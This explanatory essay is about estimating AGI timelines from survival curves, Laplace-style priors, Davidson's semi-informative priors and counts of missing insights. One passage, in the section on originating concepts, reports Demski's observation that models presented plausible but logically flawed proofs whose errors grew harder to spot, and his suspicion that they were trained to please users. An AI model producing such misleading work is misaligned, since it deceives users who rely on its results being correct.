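So the estimated chance that a problem lasts more than 30 years is 53%. Leaving out B and D because they are unsolved would give 33%, since only one of the three solved problems took longer than 30 years. That would make problems in general look easier than they are. Counting B as having lasted 30 years would give 60%, but B has existed for only 20.

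The curve falls to zero in the last row because someone solved the single oldest problem, which doesn't mean every problem gets solved within 80 years. The right-hand end of a survival curve often depends on very few cases. The method also assumes that B, once it reaches 30 years, will have the same prospects as C, D and E had at that age. If mathematicians now pose harder problems than they did in 1900, the curve will underestimate how long the new ones take to solve.

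### A half-life for mathematical conjectures

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied this method to conjectures, which are mathematical statements that have been proposed but not yet proved or disproved. It collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved each one, and updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports that the survival curve closely follows an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, so about half the conjectures are still open after 117 years and about a quarter after 234.

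An exponential curve means a constant yearly rate, so the formula from the first section applies. The rate is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life:

Yearly rate = 0.693 / 117 = 0.0059, or 0.59% a year

Chance of a resolution within ten years = 1 − exp(−0.0059 × 10) = 5.8%

Chance of a resolution by age 167 = 1 − exp(−0.0059 × 167) = 63%

Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, 167 years before it was proved. By this estimate, about 37% of conjectures stay open longer than that, so its age at proof was not unusual. In 1920, the same rate would have given each of Hilbert's three statements a 13% chance of being proved by his death in 1943. This forecast would not have predicted which would be proved first, but it would have avoided both of his extreme errors.

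The starting date also matters, because a survival curve in calendar years treats a decade in which hardly anyone worked on a problem the same as a decade of intense work. Derbyshire writes that nineteenth-century mathematicians largely left the Riemann hypothesis to their successors. Counting from 1900, when Hilbert put it on his list of problems, the wait so far is 126 years, and the chance of a proof within that time was 53%.

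Bergal lists several ways the sample could mislead. People may remember old conjectures better if they were solved, which would keep old open problems off the list and make the half-life too short. Hard conjectures may become famous because they are hard, which would make the half-life too long for ordinary ones. People may also remember very recent solutions better than earlier ones, which matters because mathematicians have not posed conjectures at a steady rate. Finally, few data points lie in the last hundred years of the curve. Bergal also left out the final point, at 750 years, because the share unsolved there was zero and the fitting method takes logarithms, which are undefined at zero.

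Some of these biases raise the figure and others lower it, so nobody can tell from the list alone whether 117 years is too high or too low. Hilbert's 23 problems offer a rough check, because he chose them in 1900, before anyone knew which would be solved. Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) reports their status as of June 2026, before the Riemann proof. Seven problems were resolved, three were unresolved, five were resolved for some cases, seven had the status "It's complicated", and one was too vague to settle.

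Of the ten Hilbert problems with a clear status, mathematicians had resolved seven after 126 years, or 70%, compared with the 53% that a half-life of 117 years would imply. They had resolved half of the ten by 1970, which suggests a half-life of about 70 years. But ten problems is a very small sample, and the result depends heavily on how the other thirteen are counted. The resolved share of the full list is 30% if all thirteen count as open, and 83% if every problem counts as resolved except the vague one and the three unresolved ones.

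Even a problem clearly recorded as resolved may still be open. In 1908, Josip Plemelj published what mathematicians accepted as a solution to Hilbert's 21st problem, but Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990. A survival curve drawn in 1950 would therefore have shown the problem as solved after 8 years instead of 90.

### Why the rate should fall with age

Some problems are easier than others, and this alone should make the yearly rate fall as a group of problems gets older. Suppose that half the problems in a set are easy, with a rate of 5% a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.5%. At the start the average rate is 2.75%. After 50 years mathematicians have solved about 92% of the easy problems but only 22% of the hard ones. Most of the remaining problems are hard, so the average rate has dropped to 0.93%. After 100 years it is 0.55%.

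The problems still open after that century are a different mixture from the original set, though no problem became harder. As in the first section's example of an uncertain rate, the longer a problem of unknown difficulty stays open, the more likely it is to be one of the hard ones.

A constant rate fits the AI Impacts curve well, so the curve doesn't show the expected fall. One possible reason is that easy conjectures never entered the sample, because a statement proved within a few months becomes a theorem before it can become a notable conjecture. Another is that the number of mathematicians grew enormously over the same centuries, which could have raised the rate for old problems while the mixture was lowering it. Either way, the constant rate describes only this list. Someone who applies it to a new problem that is not yet known to be difficult will probably underestimate the chance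 of an early solution.

### Mathematics as a reference class for AI

Bergal suggests the half-life as a starting point for AI only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones. They are alike in some ways, since both may require a new idea, and bright people can work on either for years without knowing how close they are to a solution. But mathematics has unusually good records, in which a conjecture has a fairly definite statement and a date. There is no agreed list of the ideas missing from AI, if there are any, and no record of when each was first posed as a problem.

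The differences mostly suggest that useful AI ideas should come faster than the conjecture rate:

- *Freedom of route.* A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to establish that exact statement. AI developers can use any method that produces the ability they want, just as Crazy Stone got round the problem of judging a Go position without solving it in the way experts had imagined.
- *Feedback.* An AI researcher can often try half an idea on a computer and measure whether it helps. Half a proof may be worth nothing.
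- *Effort.* AI companies spend far more money and employ far more people than have ever worked on a typical conjecture.
- *Selection.* Many famous conjectures became famous by resisting attack. Nobody has selected the next idea in AI for its difficulty.

An important difference in the other direction is that mathematicians know what they are trying to prove. If AI researchers lack a concept that they can't yet describe, they may be working on the wrong questions, as physicists were when they mistook fission products for new heavy elements. A list of well-stated conjectures contains no information about how long it takes to find such a concept.

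The forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class. The conjecture rate gives a single missing idea a 5.8% chance of arriving within ten years. Alexander's rule of thumb is that a wait tends to last about as long again as it already has. The last idea as big as the LLM came nine years ago, so his rule gives the next one a 53% chance of arriving within ten years. Mathematicians remember the conjectures partly because they were hard. Alexander's figure comes from a single interval, between ideas that are remembered because they worked.

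## Estimating the chance from years without success

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and they have not succeeded yet. Several rules can be used to estimate the chance of success from a run of failures like this. For the ten years after 2026, the estimates range from under 3% to over 12%, almost entirely because the rules use different assumptions about the chance of success before anyone had tried.

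### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. He assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely before the first trial.

For AGI the trials are years, and all of them have failed. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n failures, each possible value of p therefore keeps a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, so large values lose nearly all their weight and small ones keep most of it. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under these weights, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

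P(next trial succeeds) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] / [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2)

The result equals the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Without these additions, the share would be zero out of n, and the forecaster would have to call AGI impossible.

To cover several years, multiply the chances of failure: (n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves:

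P(success within the next m trials) = m / (n + m + 1)

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, applied this rule to AGI. He counted 64 years without success from 1956 through 2020, so the rule gave a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI would arrive in the 16 years to the end of 2036. He then argued that the rule was unsuitable.

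One fault of Laplace's rule of succession is that it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability and within ten years with 91%.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere partly defended the rule in a comment on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Sempere noted that the Dartmouth researchers were very optimistic, since they proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. But an advance on one problem is much less than AGI. Davidson replied that such a transformative technology has rarely, perhaps never, come from so little effort.

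The other fault is that the answer depends on the length chosen for a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who both have a record of ten years without an earthquake. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron treats each year as a trial and gets 48%. They disagree because, before seeing the record, each assumed even odds of an earthquake in a single trial, which implied a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first decade for Ada and 91% for Byron.

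This fault now barely affects forecasts of AGI. Counting in days instead of years changes the chance by 2036 only from 19.8% to 20.0%, and Sempere made a similar calculation to defend the rule. Davidson agreed, but added that the length of a trial stops mattering only after Laplace's rule would have given AGI a high chance of already existing. The rule gave 64 straight failures a chance of 1/65, or about 1.5%, so a forecaster who uses it has to accept that something very surprising has already happened.

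### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced the even odds with an estimate based on history. A *prior* is a probability that someone holds before taking some piece of evidence into account, and he called his priors "semi-informative" because they use a little outside knowledge but nothing about how AI works. They have four inputs:

- the *first-trial probability*, which is the chance of success assigned to the first period of effort, before any failure;
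- the number of *virtual successes*, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds that starting estimate;
- the *start date*, from which failures count as evidence;
- the *trial definition*, which can be a year, an amount of research or an amount of compute.

If v is the number of virtual successes and n the number of failed trials, then:

P(next trial succeeds) = v / (v / first-trial probability + n)

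The term v / first-trial probability is the total number of imaginary trials, of which v succeeded. Each real failure adds one to that total. Laplace's rule is the special case where v is 1 and the first-trial probability is 1/2.

The value of v determines how much a run of failures lowers the estimated chance of success. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 years then pass without success. The chance for the next year falls to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson thought a fall to 1/1,100 much too large, because a century of failure would have a probability of about 37% even if the yearly chance really were 1/100. He thought a fall to 1/110 too small for someone who was unsure of the starting figure to begin with, and he settled on values of v between 0.5 and 1.

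His main example uses v = 1, a start in 1956 and a first-trial probability of 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2021, the chance for 2022 is 1/365. The probability that it doesn't arrive in any of the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. So the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

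Whenever v is 1, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

P(success within the next m trials) = m / (1 / first-trial probability − 1 + n + m)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the first two terms come to 299, so the forecaster reasons as if people had already failed for 299 years before 1956. Under Laplace's rule, the forecaster imagines one year of earlier failure.

### Where 1/300 came from

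Davidson looked for a first-trial probability that would have been reasonable for other ambitious projects. He used four reference classes:

| Reference class | Argument | First-trial probability | His view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Most informative |
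| Technologies with a huge effect on work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | About ten were under way, and he expected fewer than 0.5 to succeed within ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Mathematical conjectures | The half-life of 117 years | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The conservative estimate in the top row implies a 25% chance of success in the first century of work, and the optimistic one implies about 50% in the first 50 years. Davidson used all four classes to choose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. He called each argument fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more.

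The best data in the table are for the class he trusted least. His most trusted class contains only projects that succeeded, so its 75-year median leaves out fields where researchers are still trying. He lowered his estimate to allow for this, but he had no count of the failures and had to judge how much to lower it.

Sempere suspected that Davidson had counted the same evidence twice. People call AGI highly ambitious partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, so a low first-trial probability may already reflect the failures that the formula then counts again. Davidson answered that AGI would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, because it would automate nearly all labour. He conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range and made it too conservative.

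The start date has only a modest effect on the estimate if early years are given less weight than modern ones. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Davidson considered 2000 because he estimated that people could first afford a computer as powerful as the brain around then. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, lowers the chance to 0.22%, but this counts a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. When he weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance was about 3%.

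### Counting research and compute instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of research effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. If that total grows by the same percentage every year, each year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

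He assumed that a research field normally grows 4.3% a year and that AI research grows about 11% a year. At those rates, each year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a normal year. The 64 years through 2020 then count as about 159 trials and the next 16 as about 40, so the chance by 2036 is about 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Having 2.5 times as many trials only doubles the chance because it also increases the number of past failures.

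For compute, a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone had used to develop an AI system. To set the chance of success per trial, Davidson had to estimate how much compute was worth as much as a given amount of research. He used an OpenAI analysis in which better algorithms had cut the compute needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings of efficiency. The total stock of research roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute.

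He assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that the largest training run would by then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. His estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7% with the smaller budget and 13% with the larger. He averaged these with higher figures from versions based on the brain and on evolution to get 15%.

His final estimates combined the three kinds of trial and left some probability that AGI is impossible. They describe what he thought reasonable at the start of 2021:

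| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | Mostly 1956 | Mostly 2000 or later |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by the end of 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
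| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The weights in the table are starting weights. A version that gave a high probability to AGI by 2020 loses weight to versions that implied a longer wait, so an optimistic starting point can produce a pessimistic forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 gave 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. By 2020, the years without success would have raised the probability of "impossible" above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be below 2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, the probability of "impossible" rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

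### The count at the end of 2026

If AGI does not arrive in the last weeks of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years since 1956. With v = 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 is then 10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or 2.6%. Under Laplace's rule it is 10/81, or 12%.

| First-trial probability | AGI by end of 2036, given none through 2020 | AGI by end of 2036, given none through 2026 | Median further wait after 2026 |
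|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 71 years |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% | 119 years |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

The figures fell mainly because six of the sixteen years have passed. The failures in those years added little information. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they lowered the chance of success in the next year from 1/364 to 1/370. They are also a weak test of the method, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 gave AGI only a 1.6% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2026, and Laplace's rule gave it 8.5%.

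Davidson made a similar update in advance, calculating that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the central figure of his combined estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. He used his 2021 projection that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $1 billion and, with cheaper hardware, use about 22,000 times as much compute as in 2020. If training runs have been tripling in size each year, as Wiblin says available compute does, they will pass that level around 2029. With up-to-date inputs, the same method would therefore count more trials before 2036 and give a higher chance than 4.6%.

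### Removing the trials

Sevilla and Erdil fixed the problem of trial length by cutting time into ever shorter trials. Suppose people have waited T years, and each year contains k trials. Laplace's rule gives a chance of kt / (kT + kt + 1) for the next t years. As k grows, the 1 stops mattering, and the result no longer depends on k:

P(arrival within t years, after T years of waiting) = t / (T + t)

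At the end of 2026, after 70 years without AGI, the chance that it arrives within the next ten years is 10/(70 + 10), or 12.5%. The median further wait is 70 years, the same as the wait so far.

The formula also follows from the yearly rate. If the rate is constant but unknown, and every positive rate is equally plausible at the start, then after T years without success each rate keeps a weight of exp(−rate × T). The chance of t more years without success is the average of exp(−rate × t) under these weights, with the integrals running over all rates from zero upwards:

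∫ exp(−rate × (T + t)) d(rate) / ∫ exp(−rate × T) d(rate) = T / (T + t)

So a flat prior over rates yields the rule. The essay *Survival Times and Probabilities* reaches the flat prior by starting with one that favours low rates, w × exp(−w × rate), and letting w shrink to zero. Keeping w in the calculation gives t / (w + T + t), where w acts as extra years of imaginary failure before the real ones. Setting w to 0 gives Sevilla and Erdil's rule, 1 gives Laplace's rule with yearly trials, and 299 gives Davidson's main example.

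A flat prior strongly favours quick success, though it may look neutral. It treats a rate between 1 and 2 successes a year as just as plausible as one between 0 and 1, and so on without limit. After one month of work on any project, however hard, the rule gives even odds of success within the next month. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about one more month, when we know that most buildings last much longer.

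Sevilla and Erdil first considered a prior proportional to 1/rate, which stays the same whether people measure time in years or months. It fails when there have been no successes, because it puts so much weight on tiny rates that the chance of success in any future period is zero. They fixed this by adding one virtual success, which multiplies each weight by the rate and makes the prior flat. They warn that the rule gives poor guidance when forecasters have good reason to expect a long wait but have observed only a short one.

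### The Gott and Lindy rules

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula by a different argument. Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, retells how Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969. Gott reasoned that there was nothing special about the moment of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall anywhere in the Wall's lifetime. There was then a 50% chance that he was in the first half, in which case the Wall would last at least as long again as it already had. In general:

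P(the future lasts at least Y times as long as the past) = 1 / (1 + Y)

Setting Y to t/T gives Sevilla and Erdil's result, a chance of T/(T + t) that a wait of T years continues for another t years. Alexander's rule of thumb is the same formula with a later starting date, so it gave the next idea as big as the LLM a 53% chance within ten years, compared with 12.5% for AGI. Neither calculation contains any information about whether one more such idea would be enough for AGI.

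The physicist Carlton Caves showed where Gott's argument goes wrong in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He grants that someone who knows neither the start nor the end of a process is equally likely to be at any point in it. But once people know its present age, the forecast depends entirely on how long they had expected such a process to last. If a play is booked for exactly 100 nights and tonight is the tenth, 90 nights remain, whatever Gott's rule gives. Caves concluded that the rule is suitable only when nothing about the process suggests a typical duration.

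One of Gott's published forecasts shows how ignoring such information can weaken an estimate. In 1996 he considered the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917, and gave 95% confidence that they would next win between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's rule had given them a 10% chance of winning by then. Caves calculates that giving each of about 30 teams an equal chance every season would have put the figure at 26%. Applied to AGI at the end of 2026, Gott's 95% range runs from less than two more years to about 2,700 more years, which is so wide that it is hard to get wrong but not much use.

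A dated record of past successes narrows the range of estimates. In 2022 Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. Using only the date of the most recent such earthquake, seven years earlier, they got 52%. They got 62% using the last three and 56% using the last 14, which go back to 1906. AGI has no previous arrivals to count, so the starting assumption matters much more.

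The *Lindy effect* is the tendency for things that have already lasted a long time to last longer. People often explain it by a fall in the rate at which things end, as when a book that has survived its first century becomes less likely to be forgotten. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that it also arises when the rate is constant or even rising, as long as the rate is unknown. A long wait is evidence that the rate is low. For AGI, this means that a forecaster's estimate of the chance of success in the next year could fall with each failure while the true chance rose, because researchers were making progress that a count of failed years doesn't measure.

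### Whether there was ever a first trial

The main objection to all these rules is that building a technology isn't a series of equal attempts. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even after five hundred years of trying. By the late nineteenth century, after others had learned how to generate current and pump air out of glass, many inventors were making one. No attempt in that history can serve as a first trial from which to estimate the chance of success in later ones. Critics add that counting failures ignores the most useful evidence, which is what the technology can already do.

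Trial and error sometimes resembles the model. Thomas Edison's team tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments, and any of them might have worked. But the testing was a short final stage, after other people had supplied most of what a light bulb needs.

Davidson agreed that the assumption of equal trials is false but argued that it does little harm. He tried versions in which AGI needs several separate achievements, which makes success in the early years almost impossible. He set their inputs to keep the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100, because probability had moved from the early years to later ones. His reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements are still missing.

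Davidson responded to the charge that he ignored the technology by saying he did so deliberately. He was estimating how likely AGI should seem to someone who had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much research and compute went into AI each year, and that AGI had not arrived. Forecasters should then update this starting estimate on all other evidence. In 2021 he thought the evident gap between AI systems and AGI should lower the chance for the next few years, while surveys of experts pointed to higher chances over the coming decades.

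With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370. Lifland and colleagues give 35–65% to an even more capable kind of AI arriving before 2028. To update from 1/370 to that range, a forecaster must think the evidence from recent AI progress is roughly 200 to 700 times more likely if such AI is about to arrive than if it isn't. Starting from Laplace's rule, the evidence needs to be only about 40 to 130 times more likely.

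Ratios of that size are not absurd. AI agents can now do software work that takes a skilled person a day or more, which would be very unlikely if AGI were still centuries away. A forecast for 2027 depends on how unlikely this would be if AGI were 15 years away, which is much harder to estimate. Even Byrnes, who thinks LLM progress is little evidence about AGI, guesses 5 to 25 years. The calendar-year rule gives a median of 369 years, so he too must be relying mostly on knowledge that the rule leaves out.

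Some of that knowledge could lower the forecast instead. Suppose a forecaster is confident that AGI still needs three separate achievements, that researchers have been attempting all of them since 1956, and that progress on one doesn't change the chance of achieving the others. Under Laplace's rule, each had a 20% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036, so the chance of all three was 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%.

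## Counting the insights still needed

The 0.8% figure assumes that AGI needs three separate achievements. If it needed two, the same calculation would give 4%, and one would give 20%. Anyone who holds the insight-dependent view therefore has to say how many ideas are missing. To do this, people usually start from a list of things that AI can't yet do.

### The candidates

A few missing capabilities come up repeatedly. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) summarises eight interviews recorded in January 2026, mostly around the Davos meeting, with people including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. It lists continual learning, long-horizon planning, world models and robustness as missing from AI systems.

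Continual learning means learning from experience after training ends, as a new employee does. Developers fix a model's internal settings before they release it, and if they later train it on new material, it tends to lose some of what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. They argue that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always need updating. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

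But Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm his group already has. If he is right, continual learning needs engineering and money, and a forecaster shouldn't count it as a missing insight. Models still lack the ability, though. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said in late November that models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less productive at work. He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI can take over AI research first.

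Data-efficient learning is a related candidate. LLMs are trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they still seem to learn less from each example. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people, which he considered a fundamental problem. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, goes further and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

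In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the models' design and training on the same text more times, they have reached roughly the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. This is progress, but a person who has heard the same amount of language can do far more than GPT-2 could.

A world model is an internal model of how things behave, which a system can use to predict the results of its actions. LeCun has argued for years that AI needs one and won't get it from predicting text. Controlling robots and playing unfamiliar video games are reasonable tests, since a system that can't make such predictions will do badly at both. In the debate that Patel published in November 2026, even Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, expected large gains within about a year. Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would beat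 any game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed.

The hardest candidate to test is the capacity to originate concepts. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen illustrates it with a child who mostly works out what a chair is independently and only later attaches the word. He thinks that LLMs copy the concept along with the word. He counts a concept as original if the learner came up with it, even if other people already had it.

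His list is also the longest. He thinks a strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas". Evolution found them through an enormous search, in which every design got detailed feedback from how well it grew into a working mind. He thinks people have found few of these ideas, and not very impressive ones, but he doesn't say how many are left.

Some of the evidence in that exchange is now out of date. Abram Demski, an AI researcher who argued the other side in 2025, agreed that LLMs were poor at novel work. When he asked them to prove a new theorem, they usually gave a plausible proof with a basic logical error, often assuming what they had to prove. Newer models made the same errors, but the errors were harder to spot. Demski suspected that the models understood valid proofs well enough, but that developers had trained them to give users whatever they asked for. Claude's part in proving the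 Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows that at least this limit no longer holds.

A correct proof doesn't settle whether AI can originate concepts, because it may not contain a new one. Dwarkesh Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, discussed in an interview how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that AI makes papers richer and broader, but not deeper. If mathematicians need decades to recognise a deep new concept, forecasters can't soon remove the ability to originate concepts from their list of missing insights, even if AI already has it.

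### Limits that have already fallen

Demski's main reply was that developers had repeatedly got past limits like these. A model that only imitates human text can't do much better than the text. With ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI added training on human ratings, which raised the limit to the best answers people can recognise as good, even if they couldn't have written them. In September 2024 it released models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so progress on those problems no longer depended on human judgement. The method had changed twice in about four years, and Demski expected more changes. Tillman (2026) thinks the long chains of reasoning produced by the later method have probably sped up AI progress in general.

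Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies the extrapolation. Mateusz, a listener at a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Demski suggests a fix each time somebody names a shortcoming, Mateusz argued, but he should expect further shortcomings that nobody has named. Demski accepted the comparison but denied that it was bad news. He replied that AI developers who miss a shortcoming can try again, and that they don't have to fix them all, because AI that becomes good enough at AI research can deal with the rest.

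Demski's two changes shorten the forecast whether or not they were insights. If they were, AI did need new ideas, but ideas of that size were arriving every two years or so, a higher rate than it had seemed. If they were only good engineering, AI passed supposed limits without any new idea, which suggests that fewer insights are missing.

### The Median Group's model

In 2018 the Median Group, a small group that studies global catastrophic risks, made an early attempt to use a count of insights to forecast a date. Its members listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and their discoverers. The list goes back to Han-dynasty China. They found that insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate since 1945.

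The user of the model then guesses what share of all the insights that AGI needs is already on the list. With a constant rate, that guess determines the wait:

Years still to wait = years so far × (1 − share found) / share found

Without the entries from before 1945, the insights span the 73 years to 2018. Someone who thinks people have found 90% of what AGI needs would then expect to wait 8 more years. A guess of 50% gives 73 years, and a guess of 10% gives 657.

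Since nobody knows the share, the group put a probability distribution over the total number of insights required. They chose a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, so that very large totals keep a substantial probability. In its simplest form, the chance that AGI needs more than N insights is (number found / N)^a, where a smaller exponent a makes large totals more likely. Combined with a constant rate, this gives:

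P(all found within t years) = 1 − (T / (T + t))^a

Here T is the 73 years so far. If a is 1, the formula becomes t / (T + t), which is Sevilla and Erdil's rule, derived here by counting insights instead of failures. It gives a 14% chance by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2050.

The group later revised the model and openly stated its main premise, that compute is expensive and finite, and that using it well won't be enough without fundamental advances in understanding. This model produced the insight-based forecast in Epoch AI's review, which gives a 4% chance by 2030, an 8% chance by 2050 and a median after the year 3000.

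An exponent of about 0.25 roughly reproduces all three figures. To get them, someone has to believe there was an even chance that people had found less than a sixteenth of the necessary insights by 2018. The list supplies the rate of discovery, but the very late median comes from a guess about how many insights are missing, which no list of past insights can show.

The absence of AGI so far is consistent with the forecast but barely tests it, since with an exponent of 0.25 the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 was only about 3%. The premise that insights arrive at a constant rate has held up less well. At that rate, the list of insights should have grown by about 11% between 2018 and 2026, which is a poor guide to how much language models improved. By Demski's rough scale, they went from writing like a child in elementary school in June 2018 to writing like a graduate student in March 2024,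 and they have improved a great deal since. The Median Group deliberately left out gains from extra compute, so its model misses a good part of that improvement.

### The wait for several insights

A simpler model does without the total and asks only how many insights are still missing. Call this number k, and suppose that they arrive one at a time at a constant rate. The waiting time for the last of them then follows a *gamma distribution*. To find the chance that all k arrive in time, work out the chance that fewer than k do and subtract it from one:

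P(all k arrive within t years) = 1 − exp(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Here m, the rate multiplied by t, is the number of insights expected in that time. When k = 1, only the first term in the brackets remains, and the formula becomes the constant-rate formula from the first section.

One estimate of the rate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) that massive, trend-breaking breakthroughs in AI come "more like every 10 years than every couple of years". He was explaining why he gave only about a 6% chance that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027. He thought that reaching that level so soon would probably require a breakthrough, and that breakthroughs of the necessary size were too rare to count on.

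Greenblatt's judgement covered only breakthroughs that matter for automating software engineering and that lift progress above its existing trend. He assumed that the trend already included smaller advances. He did not suggest that AGI requires one of these breakthroughs, and in the same article he said that AI at least as powerful as AGI was more likely than not within ten years. One per decade is therefore a convenient number for a worked example, but it is not his estimate of how fast the missing insights will arrive.

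If insights arrive at an average rate of one per decade, the expected number in a ten-year forecast, m, is 1, and exp(−1) is 0.368. If one insight is missing, the chance that it arrives within the ten years is 1 − 0.368, or 63%. If two are missing, the chance that both arrive is 1 − 0.368 × (1 + 1), or 26%. For three, it is 1 − 0.368 × (1 + 1 + ½), or 8%.

A forecaster who doesn't know k can put a weight on each possibility and average the results. The weights below are only an illustration.

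| Insights still needed | Weight | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| One | 30% | 39% | 63% | 86% | 6.9 years |
| Two | 20% | 9% | 26% | 59% | 17 years |
| Three | 20% | 1% | 8% | 32% | 27 years |
| **Weighted total** | | **44%** | **56%** | **74%** | **7.5 years** |

More than half of the 56% comes from the top row, which sets the chance of AGI at 100% if no insight is missing. That is too high, especially for five years, because existing methods might be enough in principle but still need more compute than anyone will have by then. If the chance of AGI within ten years is 70% when no insight is missing, the total falls to 47%.

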